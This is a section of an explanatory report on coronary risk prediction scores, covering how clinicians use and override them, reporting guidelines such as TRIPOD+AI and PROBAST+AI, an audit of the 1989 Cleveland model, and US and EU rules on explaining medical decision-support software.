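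Clinicians often don't use the score at all. Douglas and colleagues note that American, European and British guidelines all accept the idea of deferring tests in low-risk patients, but that few clinics do it routinely. The Dutch doctors calculated the score for 97% of patients, but they had training, case exercises and researchers collecting their forms. Sometimes doctors lack an input that a model requires. One participant in the chatbot study pointed out that family doctors in Estonia can't obtain the fluoroscopy result used in the Cleveland model, and that they measure cholesterol in different units.

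Doctors also override scores. Poldervaart and colleagues found that doctors departed from the advice for 291 of the 715 low-risk patients (41%), usually by keeping them longer or repeating the blood test, and for 12% of the high-risk patients. They gave no reason for more than half of these low-risk patients. They cited intuition for 24%, a more likely alternative diagnosis for 11%, and logistics for 9%. In the North Carolina trial, doctors overrode the advice for 29% of low-risk patients. In PRECISE, 36% of the patients assigned to wait had a test later, about half of them because of worse, new or persistent symptoms and three in ten because the doctor or patient preferred it. The results were normal in 96% of those tested.

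Overriding the score was less clearly wasteful in the Dutch trial. Doctors admitted 67 low-risk patients, and seven of them turned out to have a heart problem caused by poor blood supply. That rate of 10% compares with under 2% for the low-risk group overall. Admitted patients have more tests, which find more disease, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates how well the doctors chose. Still, they seem to have noticed something that the score's five items missed. The trial's safety result therefore reflects both the score and the doctors' caution. Doctors who followed every recommendation might have sent a few more sick patients home.

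Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and treat a score as a rule. Andreotti and colleagues raise this concern about the RF-CL model, which they describe as a guide, and recommend involving patients in the decision about further tests. The score itself can also be wrong, as it was for one of the Dutch patients, who had a recorded HEART score of 3 and died of an unknown cause four weeks later. The patient was over 65 and had had a stroke, each worth two points, so the score should have been at least 4 and the advice should have been to stay in hospital for observation. Two troponin tests had been normal, and nobody knows whether a longer stay would have helped.

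## Meeting reporting standards and the law

A developer who wants doctors to use a coronary risk score has to convince two groups. Journal editors, reviewers and hospitals judge the research, mostly using voluntary guidelines, and regulators decide under the law whether the product may be sold. Both groups want to know who the patients were and how well the score worked, but they seldom require an explanation of individual predictions.

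### Reporting guidelines

TRIPOD+AI is the main checklist for papers that build or test a prediction model. Collins and colleagues published it in 2024 to replace the 2015 version, which dealt mainly with regression. Its 27 items apply to both regression and machine learning. Authors report where and when they recruited patients, how they defined the outcome and each predictor, how they chose the sample size, how they handled missing values, and how well the model performed in groups such as women and men.

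None of the items covers explanations. The closest is item 22, under which authors describe the full model in enough detail for other people to calculate predictions and test it. A formula, computer code or an online interface that returns a prediction is enough, even if other people cannot follow how the model works. An unreadable neural network with a public interface therefore satisfies item 22 better than a five-line point score whose owner keeps the points secret.

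Authors should describe what to do in daily use when an input is missing or unreliable, and how much expertise users need, two items that are easy to overlook. A paper on the Cleveland model would have to specify which formula a family doctor without fluoroscopy should use instead. Collins and colleagues also stress that the checklist covers only reporting, so a bad study can still satisfy every item. They did not consider large language models when they wrote it, but they expect many of the principles to apply.

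Studies of how accurately a program detects a disease, such as one comparing an ECG network with angiograms, follow STARD-AI instead. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) describes how a process involving more than 240 people added 18 new or modified items to the 2015 checklist. Authors now report who labelled the data, which machines recorded them, and whether the patients have the mix of disease that doctors would see in practice.

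STARD-AI has no item on explanation either. Its last item covers whether the program's outputs are stored and can be audited "if necessary". A completed form from one study, *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, gives no page number for that item, or for sample size, the analysis of errors and bias, or the availability of data and code. The form makes these gaps easy to spot, but an editor still has to insist that the authors fill them.

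DECIDE-AI applies when doctors first use a program on real patients in a small study. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) drew on 151 experts from 18 countries. The guideline treats the doctors as study participants alongside the patients, because a program's effect depends on who uses it and how. Researchers should report, for example, whether users got better with practice, or state that they did not measure this and why. A comparison with doctors working unaided is optional, since such small studies can rarely show a difference.

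The DECIDE-AI group discussed an item on interpretability but left it out. Some experts thought that explanations help users trust a program and combine its output with the rest of the patient's record. Others replied that a prediction may be clinically useful even if no one can interpret it. The group also found "no generally accepted way of quantifying or evaluating interpretability". It dropped an item on users' trust for a similar reason. An item needed the support of 80% of the voting members, so contested subjects tended to be excluded. Vasey and colleagues say the omission reflects a need for more research rather than a lack of interest.

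FUTURE-AI is the only one of these guidelines that covers explanation. Its 117 experts agreed on 30 recommendations for building and running medical AI, two of them about explanation. Developers should first work out with the intended users whether they need explanations and what kind. They should then test with users whether the explanations are correct and what effect they have. The guideline "highly recommends" defining the need but only "recommends" the test.

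Those strengths seem reversed. An untested SHAP chart can mislead a doctor, so a developer who skips the test would do better to leave out the chart. The first recommendation is still useful, because users may conclude that they need no explanation. Other parts of FUTURE-AI would have helped with the Budapest problem, because they cover testing the model at each new site, recalibrating it if it performs worse there, and auditing it periodically afterwards.

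### Auditing the 1989 paper

PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging whether a study is trustworthy. It has 16 questions about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they tested it (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025). The questions fall into four domains: participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. None of the questions covers model explanations. An assessor answers each question on a scale from "yes" to "no", or with "no information", and then rates each domain.

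The two parts lead to different conclusions, because weak methods in building a model make it likely to predict badly, while weak methods in testing it mean the published accuracy may be too high or too low. Moons and colleagues compare a model to a drug, which a company develops once and researchers can test many times. The Detrano paper covers both building and testing, so both parts apply to it.

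**Participants.** The 303 consecutive Cleveland patients are a sound source for a model of disease on angiograms. They represent people already referred for angiography, not people who see a family doctor about chest pain. PROBAST+AI has separate ratings for quality and applicability, so the same data can be rated good for quality but poor for a particular use. Applicability to a clinic in 2026 is also poor because the patients date from 1981 to 1984 and few clinics now offer fluoroscopy to look for calcium.

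**Predictors.** This is the strongest domain. The staff who read the tests did not know the angiogram result, and every predictor was available before the angiogram. It is less certain that predictors were assessed in the same way for everybody in the validation at other hospitals. Doctors in three countries may have classified chest pain differently, which could have contributed to the calibration errors there.

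**Outcome.** Every patient had an angiogram, which is an appropriate reference. The tests were read without knowledge of the angiogram results, but PROBAST+AI also covers whether the angiograms were read without knowledge of the test results. A cardiologist who knows that the thallium scan was abnormal may judge a borderline narrowing to be 50% rather than 45%, which would make the scan look like a better predictor than it is. Unless the angiogram readers were blinded too, an assessor should mark this question down.

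Most of the problems are in the analysis used to build the model. With 139 diseased patients, the full formula barely met even the old rule of ten diseased patients per weight. Detrano and colleagues also discarded information by scoring chest pain in equal steps and by recording fasting blood sugar only as above or below 120 milligrams per decilitre, so that a patient at 121 counted the same as one at 300.

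An assessor would also ask how the researchers chose the 13 variables, since the longer public files contain 76. If they kept the variables that happened to predict disease best in these patients, the weights will be too large. The usual remedy is to shrink all the weights slightly towards zero, but few medical researchers did this in 1989. Choosing the 352 sets by clinical relevance was safer, because a judgement about which tests doctors order together does not depend on chance patterns in the data. Missing values matter little in the Cleveland data because only six patients had any.

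Detrano and colleagues tested the unchanged formulas on patients from other hospitals, which rules out leakage and is more than many current papers do. However, two of the three test groups were too small by an older rule of thumb, which calls for at least 100 patients with the disease and 100 without. Budapest had about 162 and 263, but Long Beach had about 150 and 50, and the Swiss hospitals had about 116 and 27.

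Missing data are also a larger problem outside Cleveland, where almost no patient has a fluoroscopy result in the public files. The researchers summarised calibration as an average of five gaps, so errors can cancel out. They could not have drawn a decision curve, because the method dates from 2006.

These are one reader's ratings, and another assessor could defend slightly different ones:

| Domain | Building the algorithm | Testing it in other hospitals |
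|---|---|---|
| Participants | Low concern | Low risk of bias |
| Predictors | Low concern | Unclear |
| Outcome | Unclear | Unclear |
| Analysis | High concern | Low to unclear for Budapest, high for the others |

Moons and colleagues point out that a good test of a badly built model can still give trustworthy results. The Budapest test comes fairly close to that, so its finding that the probabilities were ten points too high deserves more confidence than the formula does. CADENZA needs a separate assessment of its testing only, because other researchers had built it earlier.

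Ratings depend heavily on how strictly assessors apply the tool. In PROBAST+AI, a single "no" is a warning, and the assessor still judges how to rate the domain. The review *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* used a harsher rule, under which any "no" or "probably no" put the domain at high risk. By that rule, the Budapest test would probably fail on predictors or outcome and get the same overall mark as a study that tested a model only on the patients used to build it. The harsher rule is easier to apply consistently, but it hides this difference, which a hospital would want to know about.

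The paper does not print the weights for its 352 formulas. This is its most practical fault, and the tool has no question that covers it. The weights amount to a few thousand numbers, too many for a journal article in 1989, but they would fit easily in an online file today. Without them, nobody can repeat the tests with the original formulas. A researcher can refit the formulas to the public Cleveland file, but that file's pain labels are reversed, and the Budapest file lacks 131 of the patients. Item 22 of TRIPOD+AI would have required the weights, so an editor needs both TRIPOD+AI and the tool.

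### United States: can the doctor review the basis?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing disease as a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision support software that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as an ECG trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
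3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The last condition is the closest American device law comes to a duty to explain. It covers the whole basis of a recommendation, including more than the model's weights. Under FDA guidance, a developer should tell doctors which patients the software is for, which inputs it uses, how its logic works in plain language, and what data and tests support it. Doctors should also learn when a patient's data are missing or unusual. A page stating that the RF-CL model was built on data from Danish patients referred for CT, and that it never gives an estimate above 45%, would provide much of this information, while a SHAP chart alone would omit most of it.

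The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. The 2022 version had excluded software that gives a risk score for a specific disease, because the agency considered such a score to go beyond supporting a recommendation. Under the new version, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A cautious developer would still show the reasonable options for each range of risk next to the percentage, such as CT angiography and functional imaging at 17%.

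Software that fails a condition is a device, and the developer usually has to show the FDA that it is safe and effective for its intended use before selling it. In June 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles for devices based on machine learning, which advise developers to communicate a device's purpose, performance, known limitations and, when available, its logic. The principles are not binding, and the words "when available" allow for devices whose logic no one can describe.

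Under the exemption, a developer does not have to prove to the FDA that its software works if doctors can review it. A program based on Diamond and Forrester's 1979 table would be easy to review, but it would overestimate the probability of CAD in modern patients by roughly a factor of two. The law relies on the doctor to notice this error. A doctor could see that the table is from 1979, but could not work out from the table alone how far off it is.

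### European Union: device rules and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, has no comparable exemption for software that doctors can review. It covers software that a manufacturer intends for the diagnosis or prediction of disease in individual patients. Software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa at least, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. For all these classes, an independent body must check the manufacturer's evidence. The manufacturer must provide clinical evidence and state the intended patients, the intended users, the performance and the remaining risks, but does not have to explain individual results.

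The same rules apply to a logistic regression and a neural network. Software with a declaration of conformity from before May 2021 has more time to comply and can stay on the market until the end of 2028 if its maker met certain conditions, including applying early to an independent body.

The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems. An AI system belongs in this group if it is a medical device that needs an independent check, or if its use appears on a separate list in the Act. That list includes systems for triaging emergency patients. The main duties on explanation are these:

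- The provider designs the system so that users can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and supplies instructions that cover its accuracy and limits.
- Those instructions also describe any features that help to explain an output, where the system has them.
- The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too readily, and override or ignore it.

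None of this requires a provider to use a readable model or attach a post hoc explanation. The phrase about features that help explain an output applies only to systems that have such features. An ECG network with clear instructions, tested performance and an easy way to overrule it could comply.

The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 and EU lawmakers negotiated in 2026, moves that date to 2 August 2028. It moves the date for uses on the separate list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In December 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the device rules that would exempt medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements. A coronary score sold as a medical device therefore does not have to meet the high-risk duties in late 2026, and those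 duties could still change.

A rule on chatbots took effect earlier, in August 2026, and requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. The chatbot that explained the Cleveland decision tree would fall under this rule, but a notice saying "this is AI" would not have helped the one user, out of five, who confused the language model with the tree.

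The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on a system from the separate list and significantly affect them. The right does not cover a score that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Where the right applies, the patient can learn what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A doctor could meet this requirement without describing the network's weights, by saying that the program put the patient in the low-risk group, that two blood tests were normal, and that both facts led to the discharge.

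Data protection law may fill part of the gap. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can obtain meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision that seriously affects them. A decision is not fully automated if a doctor considers the score before deciding. But in 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, a hospital that refused a scan to everyone who scored 5% or below, without a doctor's review, might have to explain to those patients how the score works.

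A new EU directive on product liability gives manufacturers another reason to keep good records. It treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for an injured patient to prove, the court can presume the defect. A manufacturer that can reconstruct how its software calculated a score of 12% for a particular man can better answer such a claim.

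### A chart, a calculator and a network

These rules apply differently to three products that address the same clinical question. The first is a printed chart of the RF-CL model's 90-cell table. The second is a web calculator in which a doctor enters age, sex, symptoms and risk factors to get the figure from the same table. The third is a neural network that estimates the probability of CAD from a resting ECG.

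| | Paper chart | RF-CL web calculator | ECG network |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Outside it in practice | Probably exempt if doctors can review its basis | Device |
| EU device rules | Outside them in practice | Probably a device, class IIa or higher | Device, class IIa or higher |
| EU AI Act | Does not apply | Probably does not apply | High-risk duties from August 2028 |
| AI Act right to an explanation | No | No | Only for a listed use, such as emergency triage |

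Regulators generally leave a printed chart alone because it is published medical knowledge, like a textbook page. However, a 2024 US federal anti-discrimination rule also covers decision tools that are not automated. It requires health providers who receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination that results from inputs such as race. A clinic that still used a printed card with separate formulas for Black and white patients would have to consider this rule.

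The calculator gives the same 17% as the chart for the 53-year-old man, but in Europe it probably still needs an independent check. The check is worthwhile even for a program that only looks up a cell in a table, because software can introduce errors, as with the reversed pain menu and the calculator that jumped above 85% after a single tick. A reasonable check would focus on whether the menus match the data behind the model and whether the program returns the published figure for all 90 cells, which a tester could confirm in an hour.

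In the United States, whether the calculator is exempt from medical device regulation depends on its design. If it displays the table, the man's two symptom points, his four risk factors and the Danish source of the data, a doctor can review the basis for the result, as the exemption requires. If it shows only "17%", it probably does not qualify. A version for patients would not qualify either way, because the exemption covers only software for health professionals. The EU AI Act probably does not apply, because the program follows a fixed table and the Commission's guidelines exclude simple systems of this kind from the definition of AI.

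In the United States, the ECG network counts as a medical device because it analyses a signal, and even a perfect explanation of every prediction would not exempt it. If a cardiologist read the same trace and typed "ST depression, 0.1 millivolts" into a calculator, the calculator could qualify for the exemption because its input would be an ordinary clinical finding. The FDA has allowed ECG networks onto the market, including one from Anumana in 2023 that detects a weakly pumping heart. For CAD, the developer would have to compare the network with angiograms or CT scans in patients like those it will be used on. Including the RF-CL model in the comparison would be wise, because the network in the ECG-SMART study ranked patients only slightly better than RF-CL did.

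### Should the law require explanations?

The dispute is mainly about what a rule would achieve. Ghassemi and colleagues oppose a general requirement, as does *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, because developers of black-box devices would meet it with unreliable post hoc charts. The X-ray experiment with the biased model partly supports this worry.

Opponents also point out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because trials had shown that it did. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a model's accuracy, unlike an aspirin tablet, changes from one hospital to another. The Detrano formulas' predicted probabilities were right on average in Cleveland but ten percentage points too high in Budapest. "There Is No Such Thing as a Validated Prediction Model" makes the same point about prediction models in general. A rule based on performance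 must therefore require fresh evidence from new hospitals and later years, which costs more than a single approval.

Rudin proposes a different rule, which would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require companies selling a black box to report the accuracy of the best readable model. The strict version would be hard to enforce, because companies and regulators would argue over what counts as equal performance and how hard anyone had looked for a readable alternative. The milder version would take little effort, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues have already made this kind of comparison, testing ten models on the same patients. Buyers could then see whether the black box offers any improvement.

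Performance tests can miss faults that a readable model would reveal, such as the pneumonia model's low risk estimates for asthma patients. This is a good reason to give regulators and independent auditors access to the whole model and its training data.

It is a much weaker reason to show doctors an explanation for every patient. A developer should have to show that the explanation helps doctors reject wrong advice, just as it must show that the prediction is accurate. A score as simple as RF-CL can meet both demands by printing its table. For a network, it may be more useful to show which patients the network was tested on, how often similar results have been right, and whether the hospital has checked the network on its own patients in the past year.
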